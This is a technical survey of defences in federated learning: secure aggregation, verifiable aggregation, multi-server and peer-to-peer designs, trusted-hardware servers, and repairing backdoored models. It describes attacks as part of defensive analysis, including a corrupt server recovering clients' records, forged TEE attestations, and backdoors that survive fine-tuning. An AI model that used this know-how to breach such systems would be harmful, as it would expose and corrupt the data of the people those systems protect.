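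These results depend on malicious updates forming separate clusters. Early in training they often don't, because the attackers' models have not yet diverged from the honest ones. Wang and colleagues found that mixed clusters slowed training but hardly affected the final model. They also tested attackers who tried to make their backdoor updates resemble honest ones. Closer resemblance weakened the backdoor, and its success rate in the honest group's model stayed near zero on digits. This single adaptive attack doesn't show that every update close enough to join the honest cluster is harmless. The theorem that guides the choice of clustering distance also assumes that updates follow a bell curve.

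A client with rare data may end up in a small cluster or alone. Its model would then suit its own data but benefit less from other clients' data. A small cluster also threatens the client's privacy, as FLCert's small groups do, so MUDGUARD has clients add noise to their updates.

When the data were very uneven, accuracy on digits fell to about 70% under attack and 71% without one. The clustering was therefore not the main cause of the drop, although average accuracy doesn't show how the most unusual clients fared.

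The protection requires a lot of communication. A round of training a photograph classifier took 48 seconds and 5.9 GB of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 GB for ordinary federated learning. Wang and colleagues also found that EIFFeL combined with FLTrust was about as accurate as MUDGUARD and did better against backdoors on rare inputs. An operator with good reference data and an honest server may therefore gain little from MUDGUARD, whose advantages are for groups that have neither.

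None of the other methods in this section protects against a corrupt server. Such a server could, for example, choose FLTrust's reference data to favour its own fake clients, or miscount the votes in LiD-FL.

| Method | Who must be honest | Secure aggregation | Risk for clients with unusual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | The server and more than half of the clients, or a larger share if their data differ | Not with an ordinary sum | Their extreme values lose influence |
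| Sign and ranking votes | The server and more than half of the clients | Yes, if clients prove that their votes are valid | The majority outvotes them |
| FLTrust, Zeno++ | The server and whoever supplies its data | Yes, with proofs such as EIFFeL's | They lose weight if the reference data lack similar examples |
| Loss-based clustering | The server, whoever supplies its data and at least one client | No, the server tests each client's model | The server may exclude them every round |
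| LiD-FL | The server and a known minimum share of clients | No, the server sees one client's update each round | Their votes can split the honest side |
| MUDGUARD | More than half of the servers, plus enough honest clients to form a useful cluster | Replaces it with shares split among servers | They may train in a small cluster or alone |

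## Checking, splitting or removing the server

Clients can depend less on the server being honest by requiring it to prove its calculations, splitting its work among several servers, or combining the updates themselves.

### What a corrupt server can do

In the secure aggregation example, clients A, B and C hold 5, 12 and 20, and an honest server announces a sum of 37. A corrupt server can announce 60 instead, and the clients cannot tell. It can also claim that C dropped out and announce 17. If it excludes the same hospital in every round, the model may work badly for that hospital's patients.

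A server can expose one client's update by sending different models to different clients. Suppose it sends A the real model, and sends B and C a model altered so that their updates are zero. The sum of the three updates is then A's update. The server doesn't need to pack the cohort with fake clients to do this.

A server can also send a client an altered model that makes its update expose training data, as in Boenisch and colleagues' attack on photographs. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, tested such an attack on a client with 2,048 income records. The server recovered every record exactly within 11 rounds and used a twelfth to confirm that they were correct. This confirmation matters because a person can tell when a photograph is garbled but not when a row of figures is. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even in its most favourable setting.

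The attack requires a model whose first layer is fully connected (every input feeds every unit), which is common for tabular data. In the main test, the client trained on all its data in a single step each round and used the parameters it received without checking them. The server must know the range of each input but needs no similar data of its own. A hospital could meet these conditions, but a phone that takes part only once would not give the server enough rounds.

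Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and hard to notice in realistic systems. If the server adds a layer to the model, standard software either reports an error or ignores the layer. Parameters set by hand leave patterns that a client can look for before training. The SEER attack avoids obvious patterns by learning its alterations, and it can reconstruct an image from a batch of 512. But it relies on batch normalisation, which federated systems often avoid, and on clients taking a single training step per round.

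Diana and colleagues' later attack needs neither an added layer nor batch normalisation, so part of this argument does not apply to it. But its altered first layer is very repetitive, which a client could notice. Inspecting the model before training is therefore sensible, especially for hospitals with tabular data, as long as the server's operator does not control the inspection software.

### Tying the masks to the model

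A small change to secure aggregation stops the server from gaining anything by sending clients different models. Each client can generate its masks from both the secrets it shares with other clients and a hash of the model it received. If two clients received the same model, they generate the same mask, which cancels as before. Otherwise their masks are unrelated and don't cancel.

Suppose the server again sends A the real model but sends B and C a model that makes their updates zero. A uses the masks 61 and 27, as before. Because B and C have a different hash from A, B gets 18 for the mask it shares with A, and C gets 45 for its mask with A. B and C agree on 35 for the mask they share with each other.

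- A sends 5 + 61 + 27 = 93.
- B sends 0 − 18 + 35 = 17.
- C sends 0 − 45 − 35 = −80, which wraps to 20.

The total is 130, which wraps to 30 and tells the server nothing about A's 5.

Each client computes one hash per round and sends no extra data. If the hashes differ, though, the round is wasted, and the clients don't learn why unless they compare hashes. A malicious client can also ruin a round by using the wrong hash, but it could do the same by sending a random number.

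The masks still cancel if the server sends every client the same altered model. The server then sees only the sum of their updates, which in single-step training amounts to an update from one large batch of all the clients' records. Recovering individual records from such a batch is harder but still possible in principle, and the server can't tell which client a recovered record came from.

### Proving that the sum is correct

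Clients can detect a false sum by attaching a tag, called a homomorphic authenticator, to each update. The server can add the tags, and the combined tag matches only the correct sum. In a simplified version, the clients share a secret multiplier of 7 and the secret offsets 3, 10 and 4. A tags its 5 with 7 × 5 + 3 = 38, B tags its 12 with 94, and C tags its 20 with 144. The tags add up to 276, which equals 7 times the correct sum of 37, plus the offsets' total of 17. To announce 40 instead of 37, the server would need the tag 297, which it cannot work out without the secrets.

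A single colluding client could reveal those secrets, so *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) gives each client its own signing key.

1. A trusted party generates public parameters once and then goes offline. Each client creates a pair of keys and posts the public one on a bulletin board.
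2. In each round, a client masks its update for secure aggregation. It also divides the unmasked update into a few long columns and tags each one.
3. The server adds up the masked updates and the tags, and sends both totals to the clients.
4. Each client checks the totals against the participants' public keys. If the check fails, the client rejects the result and the round is void.

For a model with a million parameters, tagging took a client 2.8 seconds and checking took 10 milliseconds. The server combined the tags of 1,000 clients in 15 milliseconds. Ten tags add 2.8 KB to a client's upload. These times were measured on a laboratory machine with 32 virtual processors, so a phone would take longer, and they exclude secure aggregation itself.

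The method also requires rounded parameters. Four decimal places preserved accuracy, but with two decimal places accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79% to 10%.

The basic protocol cannot handle dropouts, so if the server leaves a client out, the masks do not cancel. Bottoni and colleagues say that an extension could handle dropouts, but the server could then exclude a hospital, call it a dropout and present a valid sum for the others. To prevent this, the clients would need their own record of who submitted an update.

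### Proving that the server followed a robust rule

Lesaignoux and colleagues go further and have the server prove that it filtered the updates by a published rule. The rule is a form of anomaly detection, because it rejects updates whose direction differs too much from the rest.

1. Each client scales its update to a standard length and sends it to the server. It also posts signed commitments to every entry and to the original length on a bulletin board that nobody can edit.
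2. After a deadline, the server adds up the scaled updates and measures the angle between each update and the total.
3. It rejects updates whose angle is too large and averages the rest at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it did this correctly. The proofs don't reveal which clients it rejected, which makes it harder for attackers to adjust their updates to the filter.
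5. Anyone can check the proofs against the complete list on the bulletin board. The check fails if the server has omitted, replaced or added a client.

The rule was tested against six attacks, none of them backdoors, with 10–40% of clients malicious. On average, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than without an attack, about the same loss as with the median (2.8 points). The median would take much more computation to prove because it involves sorting.

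For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that the main proofs take 108 seconds to produce and 9 seconds to check. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, they estimate 30 minutes to produce and 14 minutes to check. If the server might collude with a client to accept a wrongly scaled update, every client must also prove that its scaling is correct, which adds 28 minutes of checking at the larger size.

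The commitments take up a lot of space too. Each is about 32 bytes, so 1,000 clients that each commit to a million parameters would post 32 GB per round. Such delays could be acceptable for hospitals that train overnight, especially with far fewer clients, but not for phones.

The server still reads every update, so the proofs protect the model but not the clients' privacy. If the server does not publish a proof, the clients can reject its model but cannot finish the round themselves.

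### Poisoned updates and poisoned starting models

A sum of poisoned updates is still poisoned even if the server computes it correctly. An attacker who sends −54, as in the report's first example, can tag it with an authenticator like any other number, and every check will pass. Proofs that the server applied a filter, or that updates are within a length limit, help only if the filter or limit stops the attack.

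A proof of aggregation doesn't show that the starting model was clean either. An operator can plant a backdoor before the first round, then aggregate honestly and prove that it did so. If training starts from random parameters, clients can prevent this by generating those parameters from a random number that the operator did not choose. This does not help when they are fine-tuning an existing model.

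Hospitals that take part in every round can apply each verified sum to their own copy of the model. After the start, they never need to accept a model from the server, which also rules out the altered-model attack. A phone that joins in round 500 has no such copy, so to check the model it receives, it would need either the 499 earlier sums (about 2 GB for a million parameters) or a signature from someone it trusts.

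### Dividing the work among servers

Clients can also spread their updates over several servers so that no single server can read or change them. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for two or more servers that is meant to stay private and correct as long as one of them is honest. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The servers can run rules such as Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, so the system also handles malicious clients within the limits of those rules. With the trimmed mean, it works as follows.

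1. The servers create a joint encryption key, and decryption requires all of them. They also create an encrypted random multiplier that none of them knows.
2. Each client encrypts its update, multiplied by the hidden number, and sends a different section to each server. It also publishes a commitment to every entry.
3. The servers subtract the clients' encrypted values from one another and jointly decrypt the differences. If the multiplier is 13 and two clients hold 3 and 5, the servers see −26. The minus sign shows which value is smaller.
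4. A second server checks the differences against the commitments. If they don't match, it refuses to continue and the round ends.
5. The servers use the signs to sort the values and calculate the trimmed mean.

Kasyap and colleagues compared time and traffic using a simple cap on each entry, with 200 clients and 500,000 parameters. Each client needed 0.7 seconds and sent 20 MB, and each of two servers needed 3.5 seconds. With ELSA, an earlier two-server system, each client needed 38 seconds and sent 258 MB. More complex rules need far more traffic. With 200 clients and only 100,000 parameters, FLTrust needed 0.5 GB, the trimmed mean 5.9 GB and Krum 26 GB.

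In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of clients were malicious. One of the two attacks was a backdoor, and the accuracy figures don't measure how often it succeeded.

Checking may take much more computation than Kasyap and colleagues suggest. They count the operations per parameter and state that the total does not depend on the number of clients, but their version of Krum checks every parameter for every pair of clients. With 200 clients and 50,000 parameters on each server, that is about a billion checks per round.

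A more serious problem is that PRoVEFL, as written, doesn't include a random number in each commitment, as RoFL does. If the entries lie between −1 and 1 and have four decimal places, each has only 20,001 possible values. Anyone could compute the commitment for every value and match the results to the published commitments, which would reveal the updates. Adding random numbers would prevent this, but the servers' checks would have to change.

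*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) presents Clover, a system with three servers. It tolerates one cheating server, provided no two servers collude.

1. Each client keeps only the largest entries of its update, for example the top 1%, to reduce traffic.
2. It splits each value into three random parts and gives each server two of them. If numbers wrap at 100, a 5 could become 61, 27 and 17. One server gets 61 and 27, another gets 27 and 17, and the last gets 17 and 61. No server can work out the 5 alone, but any two can.
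3. The servers move the values to their correct positions without learning those positions, then add up the clients' updates. Secret check values reveal whether a server has tampered with the data.
4. Each server adds noise for differential privacy, and the servers test whether the noise has roughly the right distribution.
5. They combine the parts, update the model and compare hashes of the result. If the hashes differ, they stop.

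In a test of Clover on a model with 431,000 parameters, with ten clients per round and 1% of entries kept, the clients sent 2.5 MB in total. Each server exchanged 201 MB with the others, and the servers took 29 seconds. With 11 million parameters, these figures rose to 65 MB, 5.2 GB and 11 minutes. Without protection against a cheating server, the larger model took about 3 minutes. Clover does not defend against malicious clients.

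PRoVEFL and Clover both stop if a server refuses to cooperate. PRoVEFL cannot avoid this because decryption requires every server, so adding servers improves privacy but makes failures more likely. If each server is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, two are available together about 98% of the time and ten only about 90%. In Clover, any two servers hold all three parts, so a modified version could finish without the third server.

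Splitting the work helps only if one attacker cannot take over all the servers. Three machines in one company's cloud account offer little protection against someone who steals the administrator's password. Different organisations should run the servers, with separate staff and preferably separate software. Even then, whoever supplies the client software could copy the data before the client encrypts it.

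### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each client sends its model directly to some or all of the others, called its neighbours, and averages the models it receives with its own. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that client $i$ gives to client $j$'s model, one round is

$$w_i^{t+1}=\sum_j a_{ij}\,(w_j^t+\Delta_j^t), \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1 .$$

Averaging takes little computation, but traffic grows with the number of neighbours each client has. A model with a million parameters takes about 4 MB. With a server, each of ten hospitals uploads 4 MB per round. If they all send their models to one another, each uploads 36 MB. In a ring, where each hospital has two neighbours, it uploads 8 MB, but its contribution takes five rounds to reach the opposite side. If 1,000 clients all exchanged models, together they would send about 4 TB per round.

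No single machine can stop the training or rewrite everyone's model, but each neighbour gains some of the server's powers. A neighbour can learn about a hospital's updates by comparing the models the hospital sends in successive rounds. If the hospital uses a plain average, a malicious neighbour can also push the hospital's model almost anywhere, because Blanchard and colleagues' result applies to this average too. The neighbour could try to install a model that exposes data and then read the hospital's next message.

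Malicious clients can also be a local majority. If one hospital in ten is malicious and the hospitals are connected in a ring, it is half the neighbours of each hospital next to it. Those two hospitals can each take the median of three models, their own and their two neighbours', which withstands one attacker but not two. The malicious hospital can also send different models to different neighbours, so the neighbours need to compare signed hashes of the models they receive.

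A small group of hospitals can work without a server and keep their individual updates largely private by using secure aggregation. Each hospital sends its masked update to all the others and adds up the updates itself. The masks cancel in the sum, so every hospital gets the same total without seeing anyone else's update, and there is no server arithmetic to verify. With ten hospitals, the other nine would have to collude to isolate one hospital's update. If a hospital refuses to send its update, the masks don't cancel, and the others have to restart without it or rebuild its masks. A poisoned update still enters the sum unless the hospitals also prove that their updates meet agreed limits.

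Kasyap and colleagues mention a serverless design by Franzese and others that combines privacy with protection against malicious clients, but consider it hard to use for large training tasks.

Ten hospitals that know one another can reasonably accept the extra traffic to avoid depending on one coordinator. Peer-to-peer training suits phones much less well. Phones are often offline, and they cannot easily verify their neighbours' identities, so an attacker could surround a target with fake clients. Peer-to-peer training also still needs someone to supply the software and the starting model.

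| Design | Who must be honest | Example cost | If a server refuses | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks tied to a model hash | Enough clients for secure aggregation | One hash per client | The round fails | Not handled |
| Authenticators (Bottoni and colleagues) | The one-time set-up and the list of public keys | 2.8 seconds and 2.8 KB per client for a million parameters | The round is void | Not handled |
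| Proof of filtering (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | The server for privacy, and at least half of the clients | An estimated 30 minutes to prove and 14 to check for 1,000 clients and a million parameters | No new model | Handled within the filter's limits |
| PRoVEFL | One server, if the commitments are repaired | 0.7 seconds and 20 MB per client for 500,000 parameters and a simple cap | The round stops | Handled within the chosen rule's limits |
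| Clover | Two of three servers, with no collusion | 29 seconds and 201 MB per server for 431,000 parameters | The round stops | Not handled |
| Masked updates sent to every hospital | At least one other hospital for privacy | 36 MB uploaded by each of ten hospitals for a million parameters | There is no server, but a missing hospital can force a restart | Not handled without proofs about updates |

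## Running the server in trusted hardware with public logs

An operator can also keep a single server and run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. The TEE encrypts its memory so that the operator cannot read it, and runs a program that the operator cannot change. Remote attestation works much as it does for phones. The chip signs a hash of the program, which anyone who trusts the chip's maker can compare with the hash of published code.

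*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google combines attestation with a key service and a public log. Each upload carries an access policy that lists the programs that may process the data, their privacy settings and how often they may run.

1. The key service, which runs in a TEE, creates a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption. An attestation ties the public key to the key service's code.
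2. The operator records the key service's code and the access policy in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
3. A phone checks the attestation and confirms that both entries are in the log.
4. The phone encrypts its data, binds the policy to it and uploads it to ordinary storage. If the operator swaps the policy, decryption fails.
5. A processing program in another TEE requests the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the program's attestation matches the policy.
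6. The program combines the data, adds noise for differential privacy and releases only the result.

The limit on repeated runs matters because each run adds fresh noise, which an operator could average out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging the results of 100 runs reduces it to 1. The key service therefore records each use in the same memory as the keys, so restarting it to erase the record also destroys the keys.

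Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the log stops the operator from secretly giving one person's phone a weaker policy. The phone would reject a policy missing from the log, and anyone can see the policies in it.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider without a participating phone can still read the log, compile the published source code and compare the hashes. Daly and colleagues note that in Google's older system, device owners could inspect the phone software with substantial effort but could not verify what the server ran.

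A TEE has no reliable clock, so outsiders still cannot confirm that the key service deletes old keys on time. The operator can also load unpublished settings while the program runs, so auditors have to check that the public code protects privacy whatever those settings are.

The key service doesn't keep out fake clients, which can still poison the model. They can no longer weaken privacy by leaving out their share of the noise, because the TEE adds all of it. The operator could also replace the finished model before sending it to phones. To prevent this, the TEE could sign the model and phones could check the signature. The policy should also fix the starting model's hash, or the operator could load a model that already contains a backdoor.

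TEEs solve two problems from earlier sections. The approved program can apply a norm bound or a median to individual updates without revealing them to the operator. A corrupt operator can't skip that step, because an altered program would not receive the decryption keys.

### From finding words to training models

Google first used the system in production to count words rather than train models. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Gboard finds common words missing from its dictionary. The program limits how many words each phone contributes, adds noise to the counts and releases only words above a threshold. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the previous method needed weeks.

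In the previous method, phones added the noise themselves, which guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 10$ per device per day against a server that inspected individual uploads. The new system guarantees $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per week, but only while the TEE is secure. Under that guarantee, one phone's data can change the odds of a result by a factor of up to 3 per week, instead of about 22,000 per day.

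A later deployment used a language model inside a TEE to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic and released only noisy totals. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (December 2025) still described model training as a promising next use.

According to Daly and colleagues, Google was training Gboard models this way by September 2026. Phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates, so the data no longer stays on the device. The access policy contains the full text of the training program. Google now defines federated learning by whether clients control how their data is used.

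| | Older system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million, collected in about 6 days |
| Time to train an English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy loss of the English model (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

Like $\varepsilon$, zCDP measures privacy loss, and lower is better. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

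The privacy gain came from collecting the data before training began, which let the program spread each phone's contributions evenly across the rounds. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of times any one device took part fell from eight to three. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, and much larger ones may need TEEs that include graphics processors.

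Uploading examples also prevents malicious clients from forging updates, because the approved program computes them. Those clients can still send bad data.

### Restored and duplicated servers

Training can run for weeks, so it has to survive crashes. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. If it restarted from round 195, it would release the round-200 model again with different noise. The key service therefore allows a restart only from the states saved after rounds 200 to 205.

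Without such a check, an operator could restore an old encrypted copy of a TEE's state (a rollback) or start two servers from the same copy (a fork). Neither requires decrypting the copy. The operator could then repeat a round with a different cohort, which can expose one client's update (see the section on admission).

Google keeps the current state in the memory of several TEEs. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that such clusters cannot safely recover if most of the machines fail at once. Their system of random client audits needs only one machine with a TEE.

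1. The TEE loads a chain of records, one for each earlier round. The latest record names the auditors for the current round.
2. The TEE sends them an attestation that includes a hash of the chain.
3. Each auditor checks the attestation and signs, unless it has already signed for the same hash.
4. Once enough auditors have signed, the TEE adds a record that names the next auditors. It draws them at random from a large pool of available clients that the server supplies.
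5. The TEE then combines the clients' updates.

To run two copies of the server, an operator would need two sets of signatures for the same hash. Suppose there are $a$ auditors, of whom $c$ are corrupt, and each copy needs $\tau$ signatures. Honest auditors sign once and corrupt ones can sign twice, so together they can supply $a+c$ signatures. A fork therefore requires

$$a+c \ge 2\tau, \quad\text{or}\quad c \ge 2\tau-a .$$

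If a share $\gamma$ of a large pool is corrupt, the chance of drawing that many corrupt auditors in one round is

$$\sum_{c=2\tau-a}^{a}\binom{a}{c}\gamma^c(1-\gamma)^{a-c}.$$

Takagi and Hasegawa calculated that 129 auditors are enough when 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of a fork and the chance of a stalled audit each stay below 1 in 100 million. With a threshold of 86 signatures, for example, a fork needs at least 43 corrupt auditors, while a random draw contains about 13. The calculated risk of a fork is then about 1 in 200 million over all 10,000 rounds. A higher threshold would make forks harder, but more rounds would stall because too few auditors responded.

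The pool also has to be large. If only half of all clients are available, the server could put every corrupt client in the pool, which would raise their share from 10% to 20%. The chance of a fork with the same 129 auditors and threshold would then be about 1 in 3,800 per round, so the system would need many more auditors.

Each audit requires a client to download about 5 KB and send back 64 bytes. With 10 million clients, most would never have to audit during a 10,000-round run. But the auditors only check the server's history and rely on the TEE for everything else, so they cannot detect a chip that signs false attestations.

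### A malicious release of the client software

The phone's checks are part of the client software, so a malicious release can remove them. The release can also copy data before encryption, accept any access policy or upload poisoned examples. If every phone installs it, every client becomes malicious, and no norm bound, median or vote among clients can help. Device checks may not detect the release either, because the phones are genuine and the developer's signature is valid.

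Google attests its server code but not this software. Eichner and colleagues explain that TEEs are not widely available to apps on phones and the code has to fit into apps that may be proprietary. Google publishes the source code instead, but that alone doesn't prove that the installed app matches it. Five measures can reduce the risk.

- With signed builds, a phone rejects software that lacks the developer's signature. This stops outsiders, but not an insider or an intruder who controls the developer's build machine.
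- With reproducible builds, the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Outsiders can compile the code themselves and detect anything that the build machine added.
- With a public release log, a phone installs only versions whose hashes are in the log. The developer then cannot secretly send one person a special version, although a bad version for everyone can still appear in the log.
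- With a staged rollout, a new version goes to a small share of phones first. Malicious code can evade this by staying inactive until the rollout is complete.
- With independent sign-off, a phone requires signatures from, say, two of three organisations that have each rebuilt and reviewed the release.

Even a small first stage can be risky. In an app with a billion users, 0.1% is a million phones, and 0.1% is ten times the share of clients that planted a backdoor in the 2018 word-prediction experiment. Operators should therefore exclude new versions from training until reviewers have approved them. An urgent security fix could then reach phones quickly without immediately influencing the model.

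The operating system has to enforce the signatures and the log, because a malicious app would skip its own checks. This limits how much outsiders can verify for Gboard, since Google develops both the app and Android. Hospitals have more control because each can compile the client software itself and delay an update until its staff have reviewed it.

### How trusted hardware has failed

An attacker who steals a chip's attestation key can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE. If the access policy accepts any chip of that type, the attacker could use that one key to obtain the decryption keys for everyone's uploads.

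In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. It extracts keys from both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its threat model excludes physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, partly because they considered them very sophisticated. This leaves a serious gap when the operator runs its own data centre, because its staff can reach the machines.

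Other attacks need only software. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misdirected traffic inside AMD processors to read and change protected memory. They also forged attestations. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, the TEE technology that Google's system uses. With that secret, an attacker can forge attestations for any firmware version.

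Side channels reveal information without breaking the encryption. For example, a machine's operator can observe how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), which has Google co-authors, warned that protected virtual machines are "not a privacy panacea". *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied similar leaks on Intel's hardware and noted that most deployments leave application developers to deal with them.

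| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Keys from Intel and AMD TEEs | AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked | Administrator control of an affected AMD server | Access to protected memory and forged attestations | AMD issued or scheduled firmware updates |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of a server with a first-generation SEV-SNP chip | Forged attestations for any firmware version | AMD saw no need for action |
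| Side channels | Control of the server | Clues about the data being processed | Largely left to application developers |

### Patches, second vendors and noise

Patching works best when clients or the key service can verify it. After Google researchers found a flaw in AMD's processor code, AMD released a fix, and a protected program can check the attestation report to confirm that the fix is installed. A key service can therefore refuse keys to unpatched machines. In December 2025, AMD also released a patch against a physical attack, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model.

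This reply fails for the chips affected by Shen and Qin's attack. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version so that an attacker who breaks old firmware cannot imitate new firmware, but anyone with the root secret can derive all the keys. AMD responded that the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. A cautious operator would still exclude that generation of chips from its access policies, since an attacker can forge a report that shows any patch as installed.

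Even if the hardware is intact, clients must trust its maker. A chip maker could certify a key for a fake TEE, and Cheu and colleagues explicitly assume that the maker does not collude with the operator. Using two vendors helps only if an attacker has to break both vendors' TEEs. Suppose each TEE has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the other. If either TEE can decrypt the data alone, the chance of exposure is 9.75%. If each holds only one share of the data, so that decryption needs both, the chance falls to 0.25%. The benefit is smaller in practice because one method can break both, as TEE.fail did. Eichner and colleagues propose combining TEEs with cryptographic protocols in future.

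Noise limits the harm from a hardware failure only if phones add it before uploading. Noise added inside the TEE protects the released result, but an attacker inside the TEE can see the data before the noise is added. In Google's new training system, such an attacker could read people's training examples. In the older system, phones uploaded only updates, which secure aggregation could hide. Adding noise on phones would restore some protection but reduce accuracy. Phones could also limit the harm by uploading less data, and the key service could do so by deleting keys sooner.

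### Code that nobody reads

Attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is safe. Daly and colleagues' appendix has a short example that sums clients' numbers and adds a random integer between −10 and 10. The example, which is only meant to show how to write a program for the system, doesn't limit each client's number, so a client that sent 1,000 would stand out despite the noise. If an operator put this program in an access policy, every hardware and log check would pass.

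Reviewers would probably catch such a simple mistake, but real systems contain far more code. Eichner and colleagues describe start-up firmware small enough for one expert to review in full, but their high-performance option also includes the Linux kernel. An operator could pay outside reviewers and have phones reject any access policy that those reviewers have not signed.

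## Limiting harm in the finished model

Some poisoning may get past every defence used during training. The server can then try to repair the combined model, for instance by training it further on clean data. Most repairs work alongside secure aggregation because the server doesn't have to assess clients or inspect individual updates.

Repair also depends less on the number of malicious clients than a median does, because the server relies on outside data instead of comparing clients. Attackers therefore gain no special advantage from being the majority, but more attackers can still do more damage, which makes the repair harder.

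*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 20%, 30% and 40% of 100 clients malicious. The attackers planted backdoors triggered by small patches in an image. The table gives averages over the three proportions of malicious clients and three kinds of backdoor. The last three rows show repairs. GTSRB is a collection of German road sign images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 backdoor success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB backdoor success |
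|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| FLAME | 57% | 68% | 65% | 47% |
| FLTrust | 65% | 68% | 71% | 55% |
| Fine-pruning | 73% | 9% | 42% | 10% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67% | 13% | 37% | 9% |
| SCRUB-FL | 78% | 4% | 91% | 4% |

As the share of malicious clients rose, average backdoor success stayed low after all three repairs, but fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse reduced accuracy more at the higher shares.

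### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to train the finished model a little longer on clean, labelled examples, so that the new training overwrites the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, which is 4% of the training data and slightly less than a single client held. Public data, volunteers or a trusted client could supply these examples. The method takes large steps early on, and Fenaux and colleagues had to cap them because uncapped steps often destroyed the model.

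Fine-tuning removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client in 20. But when that client enlarged its updates to embed the backdoor more deeply, the backdoor still worked 87% of the time after fine-tuning. Accuracy was 79%, compared with 83% without any defence. The size of the malicious update mattered more here than the number of attackers, which explains why fine-tuning worked better in the earlier test that added a norm bound.

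A server that doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the backdoor is gone, so it has to use clean accuracy alone to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues made 100 passes over the clean data and kept the most accurate version. When they paired fine-tuning with a detector, the backdoor succeeded less than 50% of the time in the version they kept. That standard is lenient because a backdoor that works 40% of the time is still dangerous.

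### Pruning units and limiting weights

A neural network is made of units that respond to patterns in the input, and a backdoor often relies on units that stay inactive on clean inputs. Fine-pruning uses labelled clean data on the server to remove those units and then fine-tune the model. In the tests above, it lowered accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 54 on road signs. Wehbi and colleagues attribute the larger loss to units involved in recognising both the backdoor and ordinary signs. A unit can also look unused because the server's data lack the inputs that activate it, such as a minority dialect.

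In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the clients find the inactive units, so the server needs only a small validation set.

1. Each client runs its own data through the model and records how strongly each unit in the last convolutional layer responds.
2. It sends the server a ranking of the units, or a vote on which to keep.
3. The server combines these reports and removes the least-used units until validation accuracy starts to drop.
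4. It sets unusually large weights in that layer to zero. If the weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a limit of three standard deviations removes every weight outside the range from −0.3 to 0.3.
5. The clients train the pruned model for about ten more rounds, and the server repeats step 4.

Wu and colleagues tested this with ten clients and 18 backdoors on handwritten digits. Pruning alone brought the success rate below 10% for only five backdoors with rankings and seven with votes. The whole procedure reduced average backdoor success from 99.7% to 4.7%, though the most persistent backdoor still worked 26% of the time. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.9%.

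The backdoor grew stronger again in step 5 because the attackers took part in the extra training. Limiting the weights a second time weakened it, but an operator who keeps training with the same clients would have to repeat the repair before every release. This version also depends more on the number of attackers, since a malicious majority could vote to keep the backdoor's units.

Limiting weights without pruning reduced average backdoor success to 3.2% on a very small network but did not work on a larger one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in the larger network can use many spare units without any of them having an extreme weight. CRFL, described earlier, combines a limit on the weights with added noise.

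### Distillation and unlearning

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the answers of an existing one, the teacher. If none of the inputs contains the trigger, the teacher's backdoor never activates, so the student has no harmful answers to copy. The inputs need no labels. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), which studied models trained in one place, found that even images from outside the model's classes can transfer useful knowledge.

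Distillation does not defend against all types of backdoor, although a survey, *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), reports that it does. In the earlier example of Southwest planes labelled as trucks, the trigger is an ordinary photograph. A server that included such photographs in its clean set would pass the mistake on to the student.

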